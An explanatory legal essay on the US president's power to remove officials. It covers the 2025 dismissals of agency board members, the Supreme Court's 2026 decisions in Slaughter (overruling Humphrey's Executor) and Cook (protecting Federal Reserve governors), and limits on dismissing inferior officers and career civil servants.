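*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended *Seila Law* to an agency that regulated a much smaller part of the economy. Shareholders of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac challenged the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose single director was also protected from removal at will. The Court held that the agency's narrower reach made no difference, since judges are badly placed to rank agencies by importance. It also refused to void everything the agency had done, and required challengers to show that the unlawful protection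 had harmed them. The Court could therefore strike down more protections without undoing decades of regulation.

That left multimember boards. The Court had never overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, and it had rejected or replaced nearly every reason Sutherland gave for it.

### The 2025 dismissals

President Trump began dismissing members of these boards soon after returning to office in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service counts dozens of dismissed officials with for-cause protection, and members of at least eight agencies sued. The administration seldom claimed to have cause, arguing instead that the protections were unconstitutional.

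The first important case combined the claims of Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections and decides labour disputes, and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. District judges put both back in office. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, let the president remove them while the cases continued, and then the full court restored them. Roll Call's *Appeals court reinstates board members Trump fired* (2025) reports that the majority thought it had to do so because the Supreme Court had repeatedly told lower courts to follow its precedents until it overturned them itself.

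In May 2025 the Supreme Court granted a stay, suspending the reinstatements during the litigation. In a short, unsigned order, it said the government would probably succeed in showing that the two boards exercise "considerable executive power". Justice Elena Kagan dissented, objecting that the Court was using its emergency docket, where it acts quickly and without full argument, to revise existing law.

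The stay formally settled nothing, but after it the president could dismiss board members and expect them to stay dismissed. In July the Court issued a similar stay that let him remove three Democrats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Reinstated Democratic NCUA Board Members Fired by Trump Return to Work* (2025) reports that Todd Harper and Tanya Otsuka, whom Trump had dismissed from the National Credit Union Administration, still took part in a board meeting on 24 July because a district judge had reinstated them and no higher court had yet suspended the order.

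By December the D.C. Circuit had changed direction. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reports that a panel upheld the dismissals of Wilcox and Harris, reasoning that both boards used the kind of executive power that made their removal protections invalid under existing Supreme Court precedent. Three days later the justices heard argument about the FTC. They could not distinguish *Humphrey's Executor* in the same way, because that decision had upheld the same FTC protection.

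### The case of Rebecca Slaughter

Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018. When he returned to office in 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a Republican as chair, as the statute allowed, and the departing chair, Lina Khan, resigned, as custom required. That left two members from each party. In March, while the nomination of Khan's replacement was pending in the Senate, Trump dismissed Slaughter and the other Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities" and cited Article II. Bedoya later resigned, so only Slaughter's claim went forward.

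Trump would have gained a Republican majority on the commission once the Senate acted, even without dismissing the Democrats. Dismissing them gave him that majority immediately and left no commissioner to vote against his appointees.

Slaughter won in the district court, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ruling. The Supreme Court suspended it and took the case before the D.C. Circuit had decided the appeal. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled against her.

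Under Roberts's test, an agency uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. He found that the FTC had three such powers.

- **Making rules.** The commission decides which business practices are "unfair or deceptive", what documents a company must supply before it buys another, and when a website needs a parent's consent to collect a child's data. Roberts thought that giving content to such open-ended statutes was executive work.
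- **Judging cases in-house.** The commission investigates businesses and can rule against them in its own proceedings. A company may have to obey an order, or risk financial penalties, before any court has considered it.
- **Suing in federal court.** The commission brings civil suits for the United States and chooses what remedies to seek. In September 2025 one of these suits ended in a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon.

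Roberts did not say whether any one of these would have been enough, but his general statement implies that it would. Most regulators have at least one of them. As a result, officials within the president's "general administrative control", a phrase from *Myers*, must be removable at will.

The government had also argued that the FTC's powers had grown since 1935. Sotomayor answered that the commission could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement cases when Humphrey served on it. If Congress had since given it too much power, she wrote, the Court could strike down the excess and keep the commissioners' protection from removal. She was probably right about the history, but Roberts's reasoning did not depend on the FTC's growth. He thought the agency had used executive power in 1935 too, and that Sutherland had described that power wrongly.

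### Why the Court overruled Humphrey's Executor

Roberts first suggested that hardly anything was left of *Humphrey's* to overrule. In his view, all that survived was the remark that an agency with no executive power need not be under the president's control. He wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it." He then applied the factors the Court weighs before overruling a precedent: the quality of its reasoning, its consistency with other cases, its workability, and how far people have relied on it.

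#### Reasoning and consistency

Roberts criticized the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor* by borrowing from Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1952 that the word "quasi" served to cover up confusion. He also questioned whether the decision was consistent with other cases, pointing out that the Court had applied it to a multimember body only once, in *Wiener*, and had devoted just one paragraph of that opinion to the Constitution. The Court had refused to extend it in both *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Seila Law*.

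Sotomayor thought *Humphrey's Executor* should have decided the case, because it had upheld the same words in the same statute. In her reading, the later decisions left it intact: *Free Enterprise Fund* accepted one layer of protection, and *Seila Law* distinguished boards from single directors. She argued that the Court had instead narrowed *Myers*, first in 1935, when it approved only its point about the Senate's consent, and again in *Morrison*. Roberts replied that she could hardly lecture the majority on respect for precedent while giving *Myers* such "shabby treatment".

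He also accused her of keeping only the parts of *Humphrey's Executor* she liked. The Court had protected the FTC because the commission supposedly used no executive power, and neither Sotomayor nor Slaughter would defend that description of the modern FTC. Slaughter had conceded much more than the dissenters. Her lawyer agreed at argument that *Seila Law* was correct and that the Vesting Clause gives the president a default removal power.

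Roberts is right that nobody can now defend what Sutherland said about the FTC. But courts often keep a rule after replacing the reason for it, as Rehnquist did in *Morrison*. Rehnquist's test was whether a protection stops the president from doing his job, and under that test FTC members can have for-cause protection even if the agency uses executive power. Roberts answered that Rehnquist had rejected the old categories "at least for inferior officers". That explains why *Morrison* did not bind the Court in a case about agency heads, but to explain why Rehnquist's test was wrong for agency heads, Roberts had to rely on his reading of the founding and of Article II's structure.

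Sotomayor also relied on the protections against removal that Congress had enacted since 1887. Roberts compared them with the legislative veto, which Congress had written into nearly 300 provisions over fifty years before the Court struck it down in *Chadha*. Sotomayor thought the comparison failed because the legislative veto broke the Constitution's explicit rules for passing laws, while no clause mentions a presidential power to remove officials. Her argument is stronger, because long practice is a reasonable guide to unclear text even though it cannot override clear text, and Roberts himself used early practice as such a guide.

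#### Reliance

Sotomayor's most concrete evidence was what Congress did after *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Within weeks, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to add removal protection, and the committee stated in its report that the purpose was to write the decision into the statute. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model. Sotomayor argued that it would not have given them so much power if it had known that the president would control them. She added that businesses and citizens had also planned on the assumption that some decisions would depend on expertise as well as politics.

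Roberts answered, "That is precisely the problem." He argued that independent agencies had never been free of politics, and that protecting them from the president left them more exposed to pressure from Congress. On the second point he quoted a 2001 article by Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the dissenters. Congress might have relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to enlarge its own power, he reasoned, but no branch can acquire another's constitutional power by "adverse possession", the legal rule that lets a long-term squatter become the owner. He added that the public had its own reliance interest in knowing whom to blame.

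Much of this argument assumes its conclusion. As Sotomayor pointed out, Congress's reliance is illegitimate only if the power belonged to the president all along, and precedent matters most when later judges think an earlier decision was wrong. Roberts replied on the practical question that the Court usually strikes down an invalid protection and leaves the rest of the statute in force, so the FTC keeps its powers and staff. But this gives Congress more to complain about, because it gave the commission those powers on the condition that it be independent, and the Court removed only the condition.

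#### Workability

Roberts listed five ways judges and lawyers had recently read *Humphrey's Executor* and concluded that nobody knew how to apply it. The case might protect every multimember agency, only agencies balanced between the parties, only those with a little executive power, only those that do not use powers the Constitution reserves to the president alone, or only agencies just like the FTC of 1935.

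Sotomayor blamed the Court for the confusion. She wrote that Congress had known how to write these statutes for ninety years, and that disputes about multimember boards had reached the justices only once in that time. In her account, the disagreement began when the Court started abandoning the precedent through emergency orders. The dates mostly support her, since four of Roberts's five readings come from judicial opinions of 2024 and 2025, and the fifth comes from Slaughter's own brief. But the 2024 opinion predates the emergency orders, so *Seila Law* probably contributed to the confusion too.

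She then made the same charge against the majority, asking how anyone would apply the new rule when the majority had promised exceptions without defining their limits.

### What the Court left open

*Slaughter* does not cover every body that Congress creates. Roberts noted that Congress has chartered the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, and neither executes the law. He also repeated a distinction from *Buckley* between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to lose their independence. Under Roberts's distinction, the board may have a better claim to keep its independence than the others she named, if it only investigates.

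The Court also did not decide how its rule applies to specialised courts that Congress created outside the ordinary judiciary, whose judges do not have life tenure. The Court of Federal Claims and the Tax Court are examples. Roberts said only that they raise a "different set of questions". Sotomayor asked why, since the Court has held that executive branch officials who decide cases are using executive power. She also asked what would happen to agencies that mostly judge disputes but do a few other things, such as the Merit Systems Protection Board. Harris had filed a brief arguing that the Board resembles a court more than it resembles the FTC. *Wiener* might help such an agency, since Roberts did not expressly overrule it and described the War Claims Commission as "solely adjudicatory". But Frankfurter's opinion in *Wiener* relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, the decision that Roberts was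 discarding.

Roberts treated the Federal Reserve separately in the same part of the opinion. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all but that part, so six justices supported the rule but only five supported the statement of its possible limits.

### What has changed for other boards

Slaughter's dismissal stands. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two of its five commissioners, neither of them a Democrat. The statute still allows no more than three commissioners from one party, but it does not require the president to appoint anyone from the other. As Sotomayor pointed out, a president can now defeat the purpose of such a limit by dismissing every member of the opposing party and leaving the seats empty.

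The dismissals of Wilcox and Harris also stand under the D.C. Circuit's December 2025 ruling. The majority held both boards' removal protections unconstitutional, the National Law Review reported. After *Slaughter*, that result is much more secure for the labour board, which enforces the law against private employers and unions, than for the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can claim to be a kind of court. The three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission have little left to argue, since their agency regulates private companies much as the FTC does. *A New Era of Presidential Authority*, by the trade group America's Credit Unions, concluded that *Slaughter* "all but ends" Harper and Otsuka's challenge, although the D.C. Circuit had not yet decided what to do with the district court's ruling in their favour.

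By July 2026, the two main financial market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had no Democratic commissioners, according to *The End of For-Cause Removal?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter's advice to clients. The firm therefore expected little immediate effect at either agency, but warned of sudden removals later and of faster changes in enforcement and rules. The SEC's statute has never contained a removal protection, though presidents and courts had behaved as if it did. It is hard to see how that assumption survives *Slaughter*.

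The ruling may matter most to the commissioners who remain. Democrats on a board with a Republican majority could write dissents and ask awkward questions, but they usually lost the vote. A Republican commissioner who disagreed with the president could change the result, and until 2025 could do so with little fear of dismissal. Sutherland wrote in 1935 that a person who holds office at another's pleasure cannot be relied on to stay independent of the other's will. If he was right, the president will often get his way without dismissing anyone, and a count of dismissals will understate the power he has gained.

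The lower courts now have to decide how far the rule extends. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, heads an office inside the Library of Congress, so it is less clear that she belongs to the executive branch. Trump tried to dismiss her in 2025, and a lower court temporarily reinstated her. On 30 June 2026, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined for now to let him remove her (CBS News, *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now*). Mount (2026) notes in *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* that this was not a ruling on the merits.

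The district judge then asked both sides for new arguments in light of the Court's decisions in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (Reid 2026). The administration has meanwhile urged the D.C. Circuit to let it remove Perlmutter while the case continues. It argues that the ruling protecting Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve gives Perlmutter no right to stay in office, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

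## The Federal Reserve exception

On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 against letting President Trump remove Lisa Cook from the board that runs the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority both times. Three justices voted against Trump in both cases and four voted for him in both, though only Justice Thomas said that the Constitution forbids Congress to protect the Fed's leaders from removal.

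### How the law insulates the Fed

Local commercial banks own and run the Fed's twelve regional banks, and a seven-member Board of Governors in Washington supervises the system. The president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them for 14-year terms, which the president may cut short only "for cause". One term ends every two years, so a president who waits for vacancies can normally expect to fill two seats in four years. The Fed also sets its own budget and funds it mainly with income from its securities, so Congress cannot pressure it through annual appropriations.

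The Federal Open Market Committee sets monetary policy, which mostly means interest rates. All seven governors vote on it, along with the head of the New York regional bank and, in rotation, four of the other eleven regional bank heads. The US president appoints none of the five regional bank heads who vote.

The Board still has power over the five regional heads. In his dissent in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Justice Thomas listed the powers that the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 gave the Board, including the power to "suspend or remove" the regional banks' officers. A president who could dismiss governors at will could install a majority on the Board, and that majority could then threaten the regional heads' jobs. Much of the Fed's independence therefore depends on the rule that a president can remove governors only "for cause".

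### Why governments tie their own hands on money

During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Roberts wrote in *Cook* that Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands", and it gave the job of maintaining a sound currency to a new bank whose directors answered to private stockholders.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the general problem, which economists call time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government promises 2% inflation, and employers and unions agree next year's wages on that basis. Just before an election, the government can cut interest rates and let inflation reach 5%. Prices then rise faster than the agreed wages, so hiring becomes more profitable and unemployment falls for a while. Breaking the promise is now the government's best option, even if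 it made the promise sincerely. But workers can anticipate this and ask for wages based on 5% inflation from the start. The government must then allow 5% inflation or cause a recession by preventing it.

Robert Barro and David Gordon gave the argument a simple mathematical form in 1983. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expect, and suppose that output rises above its normal level by b(π − πᵉ). The government would like output to be k above normal, and λ is the weight it puts on output compared with keeping inflation at zero. It therefore tries to minimise

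π² + λ[b(π − πᵉ) − k]².

If the policymaker takes expected inflation, πᵉ, as given, its best choice of inflation, π, satisfies π = λb[k − b(π − πᵉ)]. Once people foresee that choice, π equals πᵉ and inflation settles at λbk. Output stays at its normal level, so the country gets the inflation but no extra jobs.

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed as a remedy appointing a central banker who puts less weight on output (a smaller λ) than the government does. This works only if the government cannot overrule or replace that person when an election approaches. A governor whom the president can dismiss at will has, in effect, the president's λ. The drawback of Rogoff's remedy is that a central banker who cares less about output will also do less to fight a slump.

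### Does independence lower inflation?

In the best-known comparison, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers ranked the central banks of 16 industrial countries by legal independence and compared the rankings with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had clearly lower inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse.

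The correlation may not be causal. Adam Posen argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) that a strong financial industry that opposes inflation can produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. If so, a country that copied the statute without having such an industry would gain little. Sixteen countries are also too few to rule out many other explanations.

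In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Because not every contact involves pressure, he used a documented case to separate pressure from ordinary contact in a statistical model of the economy. The case was Richard Nixon's push for easier money from Fed chair Arthur Burns before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimated that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises the price level by roughly 8%, with no clear gain in output.

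That effect is large, but the estimate depends heavily on one president. The early 1970s also brought price controls, the end of the dollar's link to gold and an oil shock, and the estimate can easily include inflation that these caused rather than Nixon. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The episode also shows the limits of legal protection, since Nixon pressured Burns even though the law barred Nixon from dismissing him over interest rates.

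### The case against Lisa Cook

President Biden appointed Cook to the Board in 2022, and her current term runs to 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. Pulte alleged that Cook took out a $203,000 mortgage on a Michigan property in June 2021 and promised to use it as her principal residence for a year, and that fourteen days later she made the same promise about a Georgia property when she borrowed $540,000. Lenders often charge less for a main home, and lying to get the better rate is a federal crime.

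Within half an hour of Pulte's post, Trump wrote that "Cook must resign, now!!!" Five days later he announced that he was dismissing her for cause. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before. Mueller (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor* that Cook has called the allegations "a manufactured pretext" for punishing her votes on interest rates. No court has yet examined the facts, and the record before the justices did not include the mortgage documents.

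A district judge kept Cook in office while she sued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The government did not dispute that Congress may protect governors from removal. It argued on three grounds that the protection was weak, and Roberts rejected all three.

- **Reviewability.** The government said that only the president could judge whether he had cause. Roberts answered that the decision to dismiss belongs to the president but the meaning of the statute belongs to the courts.
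- **The threshold for cause.** The government thought any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence would do. Cook thought only poor performance in office or ineligibility for it would count, which would have excluded mortgages she signed before joining the Board. Roberts chose a "substantial threshold" between the two. Courts should consider how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and ask whether it really shows unfitness or merely offers a way to obtain a "more congenial" replacement.
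- **Staying in office during the lawsuit.** The government said a court could at most award back pay later. Roberts held that a judge may keep a governor in place in the meantime if she is likely to win.

Cook won on the narrower ground that Trump had not given her proper notice and a hearing. In 1901 the Court had said that "notice and hearing are essential" before the removal of an officer with a fixed term. Roberts presumed that Congress knew this rule when it wrote the Federal Reserve Act in 1913. Trump therefore had to give Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post telling her to resign did not meet these requirements. But the hearing can be brief and entirely in writing, and Trump may try again to remove her.

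Thomas thought Roberts had invented the hearing requirement. The Act does not mention a hearing, whereas the law creating the National Labor Relations Board, which Congress passed a month before it re-enacted the Fed's protection in 1935, expressly required one. This is a good textual point, but the government had conceded that statutes listing specific causes for removal require a hearing even when they do not mention one. That concession left the government little to argue, because it relied on the same 1901 sentence, which also covers fixed terms.

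### What the early banks prove

Roberts could have stopped there, but Thomas had said in dissent that the Fed's protection is unconstitutional, so Roberts went on to hold that it is constitutional. He relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Alexander Hamilton wanted the First Bank under "a private not a public Direction" because even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. Its directors answered to private stockholders, and stockholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Andrew Jackson vetoed renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832, and the country had no central bank until 1913, after a series of financial panics that Roberts partly blamed on Jackson.

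Thomas answered that the early banks were corporations with no government power over anyone. They did not officially set monetary policy or act as lenders of last resort. Paul Warburg, whom Thomas calls the architect of the 1913 Act, modeled his plan on Germany's Reichsbank and thought the American tradition primitive. President Wilson then insisted on adding a government board with power over private banks, and Cook sits on that board.

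Roberts replied that the banks had served as the "great regulating wheel" of the early financial system, and that a tradition may develop as the economy does. The principle that mattered to him was that politics should not control money. The early banks show that the founding generation accepted that principle, but they are much weaker evidence about removal. The president appointed five of the Second Bank's directors and, by Roberts's own account, could remove them. He could not remove the stockholders' directors because he had not appointed them. Neither bank had a real counterpart to a Fed governor, whom the president appoints but cannot freely dismiss.

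Justice Barrett objected that nobody had briefed the question, since the government had waived it, and that it deserved "much more than a few paragraphs". She also noticed a mismatch between the Court's reasoning and its order. The district judge had forbidden Cook's removal on "the grounds" in Trump's letter, meaning mortgage fraud, yet Roberts read the judge's order as blocking only that letter. Barrett's reading of the words is more natural, though neither party shared it.

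Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the Court should have issued a short ruling in the autumn of 2025 on the two questions the district judge had decided. He would have held that conduct before taking office can be cause for removal, and that the Constitution's due process guarantee did not apply because a public office is not the holder's property. He would therefore have let Trump remove Cook while the case continued. He complained that the Court had instead held up the lower courts for nine months.

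### An exception in search of a principle

According to Ballotpedia, Roberts suggested in *Slaughter* that some offices may have no executive power and gave the Fed as a possible example. He did not rely on that suggestion in *Cook*, and it would have been hard to defend under his own *Slaughter* test. Thomas noted that the Board can, among other things, fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules, ban individuals from working in banking and cap fees on debit-card purchases.

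The exception therefore rests on history. Barrett asked how history can support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. In her *Slaughter* dissent, quoted in the ABA Journal, Justice Sotomayor had already complained of "necessary but undefined exceptions". She, Kagan and Jackson could still join Roberts in *Cook* without contradicting themselves, because they think Congress may protect the heads of both agencies.

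Kavanaugh gave the most candid reason for settling the Fed's status at once. If the Court had left it open after *Slaughter*, he wrote, people would not have known whether the president could immediately dismiss several governors, and markets might have panicked. Thomas replied that such arguments are really arguments against the Constitution. Given the premises of *Slaughter*, he is right. The case for an independent Fed is strong, but it rests on consequences, and Roberts had refused to let Congress make that kind of case for the Federal Trade Commission.

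The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may now look for founding-era counterparts when other agencies claim protection. That would give courts a method for deciding these claims, but it would also make an agency's independence depend on whether something like it happened to exist in the 1790s. The resemblance can be loose, as it is between the Federal Reserve and the First and Second Banks of the United States.

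### Could protection cover interest rates but not bank supervision?

The Court did not limit the Fed's protection to monetary policy, though that would have been a tidier exception. Roberts upheld the Fed with "its existing enforcement authorities" and added in a footnote that he was not suggesting Congress could give it new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, a law firm's note to clients, treats the footnote as a prohibition, but Roberts only declined to approve such powers in advance. He seems to answer Barrett's question about whether the Fed's current powers are safe, but he does not explain why the Fed can cap debit-card fees and stay independent when a similar rule from another agency would put that agency's leaders under the president's control.

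Splitting the governors' protection from removal would be difficult because the same seven people vote on both interest rates and bank rules. If the president could dismiss a governor over bank supervision but not over interest rates, a president angry about a rate decision could cite a vote on bank rules instead. A judge would then have to determine the real reason, and every governor would know how easily a president could give a false one.

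The president might instead claim authority to direct only the Fed's bank supervision. Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, applies White House oversight to the Board's regulation of banks but not to its monetary policy. This arrangement can work while governors cooperate, but if one refuses an instruction about bank rules, the president may treat the refusal as cause for dismissal, which again raises the question of the president's motive.

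Congress could separate bank supervision from monetary policy by moving supervision to an agency whose head the president can remove. Other federal agencies already supervise many banks, so this is feasible. But a central bank that lends in a crisis needs to know which banks are sound, and it learns much of this by supervising them. Some powers also belong to both functions. For example, a rule on how much money banks must hold in reserve regulates private companies and affects the supply of credit across the economy.

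### The committee of inquiry and other pressure

After the ruling, Trump promised "appropriate action immediately". In October 2026 he set up a "committee of inquiry", the name President Taft had used for a panel investigating two customs officials. Roberts had cited Taft's committee as an example of more process than the law requires. Breuninger (2026), in *Trump appoints committee to investigate statements by the Fed’s Lisa Cook*, named its three members, who all work in the executive branch: Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic aide; Keith Sonderling, the acting head of the Office of Government Ethics; and Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

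Trump said in his memorandum that Cook "shall" attend a hearing on 5 November (PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026)). The White House later moved it to 14 December. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that in early November the two sides jointly asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit. On 16 November, Cook's lawyer Abbe Lowell wrote that she would not attend under the existing terms. He said she would consider appearing if the White House changed the panel and gave her time to study the evidence, and he objected that Hassett had prejudged the case (EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026)). In early December Cook was still a governor.

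Her refusal carries a risk, because Roberts required only a chance to respond, and the government can say that she had one and declined it. Lowell would presumably answer that she had no real chance, because the people she had to persuade had already made up their minds. Even if the government wins that argument, a second dismissal would have to meet the "substantial threshold", and a judge could consider whether Trump wanted a governor more willing to cut rates.

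Trump has given judges some evidence on that. Breuninger reports that he often urges the Fed to lower rates and has blamed a "hostile" board for the failure of Kevin Warsh, his pick for chair, to lower them. Choosing the chair is a president's most obvious lawful means of influence, but the chair has only one of twelve votes on interest rates. A president can also attack governors in public, or have officials search their financial records and refer what they find to prosecutors. *Cook* restricts these tactics only if they end in a dismissal. Roberts worried that a governor who knew any past misstep could get her fired would have that in mind when she voted. A long investigation can have some of the same effect even while she keeps her job.

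## Removing lower officers and career civil servants

After *Slaughter* the president can dismiss almost any agency head at will, but the agency head still cannot dismiss most of the staff that way. Suppose again that the president wants a weaker truck rule. He can replace a Secretary of Transportation who refuses to issue it, but the engineers and lawyers who draft the rule are career civil servants. A new Secretary may reject their draft or give them other work, but needs a good reason to dismiss them and must follow a procedure set by Congress. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to avoid these limits by telling dismissed employees that Article II overrides the civil service laws, and by moving career jobs into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, in which employees have much less protection.

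### Who may dismiss an inferior officer

*Ex parte Hennen* (1839) began when a federal judge in Louisiana replaced the clerk of his court, Duncan Hennen, with a friend. The Supreme Court refused to intervene, holding that the power to appoint an officer includes the power to remove that officer unless Congress provides otherwise. This rule can limit a president because Congress often lets department heads appoint inferior officers, and the Court wrote that "the President has certainly no power to remove" an officer appointed in that way. A president who wants such an officer removed has to persuade the department head to do it or replace the department head with someone who will.

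The Court repeated in *Free Enterprise Fund* that the department head "ordinarily" has this power. A court opinion excerpted in Libertarian Guide's *Limits on the President's Power to Remove Inferior Officers* applied the rule to the Inter-American Foundation, a small federal aid agency. Only the foundation's board could dismiss its chief executive, because the board appoints that officer. The Supreme Court also cited *Hennen* in *Slaughter*, but for a different passage, about the early practice of leaving removal to the president alone.

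In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to restrict a department head's removal of inferior officers. The Navy had discharged an engineer, Lyman Perkins, to cut costs, although the law allowed his dismissal only after a failed examination or a court-martial. The Court reasoned that if Congress can let a department head appoint an inferior officer, it can also "limit and restrict the power of removal as it deems best".

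Two strong supporters of presidential power, Chief Justice Taft in *Myers* and Justice Scalia in his *Morrison* dissent, endorsed *Perkins*. Scalia reasoned that an inferior officer works under a principal officer whom the president can dismiss at will, so the president does not need to be able to dismiss both. But in *Seila Law* Chief Justice Roberts described the exception much more narrowly, as covering inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". Most of the current litigation is about whether that phrase replaced the rule in *Perkins*.

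### The civil service laws and the Board

For much of the nineteenth century, new administrations gave government jobs to their supporters, a practice known as patronage or the spoils system. The Pendleton Act of 1883 began to replace it with competitive examinations. Kacie Candela, a former Justice Department lawyer who is appealing her own dismissal, traces the legal protections against dismissal in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason* (2026). The 1883 Act protected employees from dismissal for political reasons. In 1912 Congress also required that dismissals be for such cause "as will promote the efficiency of the service", with notice and a chance to respond.

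The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 turned these rules into the present system. To dismiss an established career employee, an agency must give written notice with reasons, let the employee reply, and then issue a written decision. The employee may appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, where an administrative judge hears the evidence and the agency must justify the dismissal. Either side can ask the three-member Board to review the judge's decision. The employee can then appeal to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

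Civil service law protects a competent employee whom the president dislikes. But refusing a lawful instruction is misconduct, and an agency can dismiss an employee for it if it can prove the refusal. Political leaders are therefore free to decide policy, but removing the employees who carry it out is slow and uncertain.

Fisk, Rosenblum and Shaw (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Scholars*, describe the civil service as a constitutional settlement that all three branches accepted as an answer to corruption. Presidents signed these laws and worked under them for more than a century. Roberts gave little weight to similar history for independent agencies, but those agencies lacked a precedent like *Perkins*, which no justice had seriously attacked.

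### How far "subordinates" reaches

*Slaughter* (2026) concerned a principal officer, but Roberts wrote that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him", which could cover a border patrol agent, a subordinate who enforces the law. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar, 2026) points out that Roberts was more careful in *Free Enterprise Fund*, where he wrote that nothing in the opinion should cast doubt on the civil service system within independent agencies. He gave no such assurance in *Slaughter*, although the government had argued that its theory covered every executive branch employee and Justice Sotomayor complained that the majority "studiously ignores" the point.

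The word "subordinates" probably comes from *Myers*, a case about Frank Myers, a postmaster and inferior officer. In ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expands Trump's power over the federal bureaucracy*, Columbia administrative law scholar Gillian Metzger called the language "extraordinarily broad" but said other precedents still protect federal workers.

Bednar thinks the narrow reading is the only defensible one. The Court had agreed to decide whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, which was about the heads of agencies. Roberts did not mention *Perkins* and wrote that the Court was not deciding the fate of officials not before it. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, described the holding as one about "principal officers" and noted that rank-and-file staff ordinarily have considerable protection.

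This is persuasive as a guide for lower courts, which must follow *Perkins* until the Supreme Court overrules it, but less reassuring as a forecast. The majority reasoned that anyone who uses the president's power must answer to him through the threat of dismissal, and it never explained why supervision by someone else would be enough. Scalia's explanation works well for the engineer who drafts the truck rule, because the rule has no effect until the Secretary signs it. It works less well for the border agent, who may have searched the car before any superior hears of it. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is also unclear whether a president must still leave the dismissal of such officers to the department head, as *Hennen* requires.

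### The immigration judges

On 14 February 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, two assistant chief immigration judges. Immigration judges decide whether people may stay in the United States, but they are Justice Department employees and the Attorney General can overrule them. JURIST's *Fired US immigration judges appeal to federal court following administrative board denial* (2026) reports that the department gave the two no notice and skipped the other civil service procedures. Jennifer Ricketts, writing for Justice Connection, a group that supports their case, argues in *Quick Take* (2026) that the evidence shows the department mistook them for new employees on probation.

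They won before an administrative judge in August 2025. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, then advised that the Board must consider constitutional objections that agencies raise. The Board had long refused to do this. In March 2026 its members reversed the August ruling, in a decision that Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *MSPB Strikes Down Tenure Protections for Immigration Judges*, take apart step by step:

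1. Immigration judges take evidence, issue subpoenas and decide cases, so they are inferior officers and not mere employees.
2. Under the phrase from *Seila Law*, Congress may protect an inferior officer only if the officer has limited duties and no significant policymaking or administrative authority.
3. Immigration judges have more authority than that, in a field of "significant consequences", so the Attorney General may dismiss them at will.
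4. The Board's power to hear their appeals depends on the protection they have just lost, so it must dismiss the appeals.

Baker and colleagues accept the first step and reject the second. The Supreme Court defines an officer as someone with "significant authority". If that authority also disqualified a person from protection against dismissal, *Perkins* would apply to hardly any inferior officers. They also think the Board ignored supervision. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), no principal officer could review the rulings of certain patent judges. The Court gave their director that power and left the judges' protection from dismissal in place.

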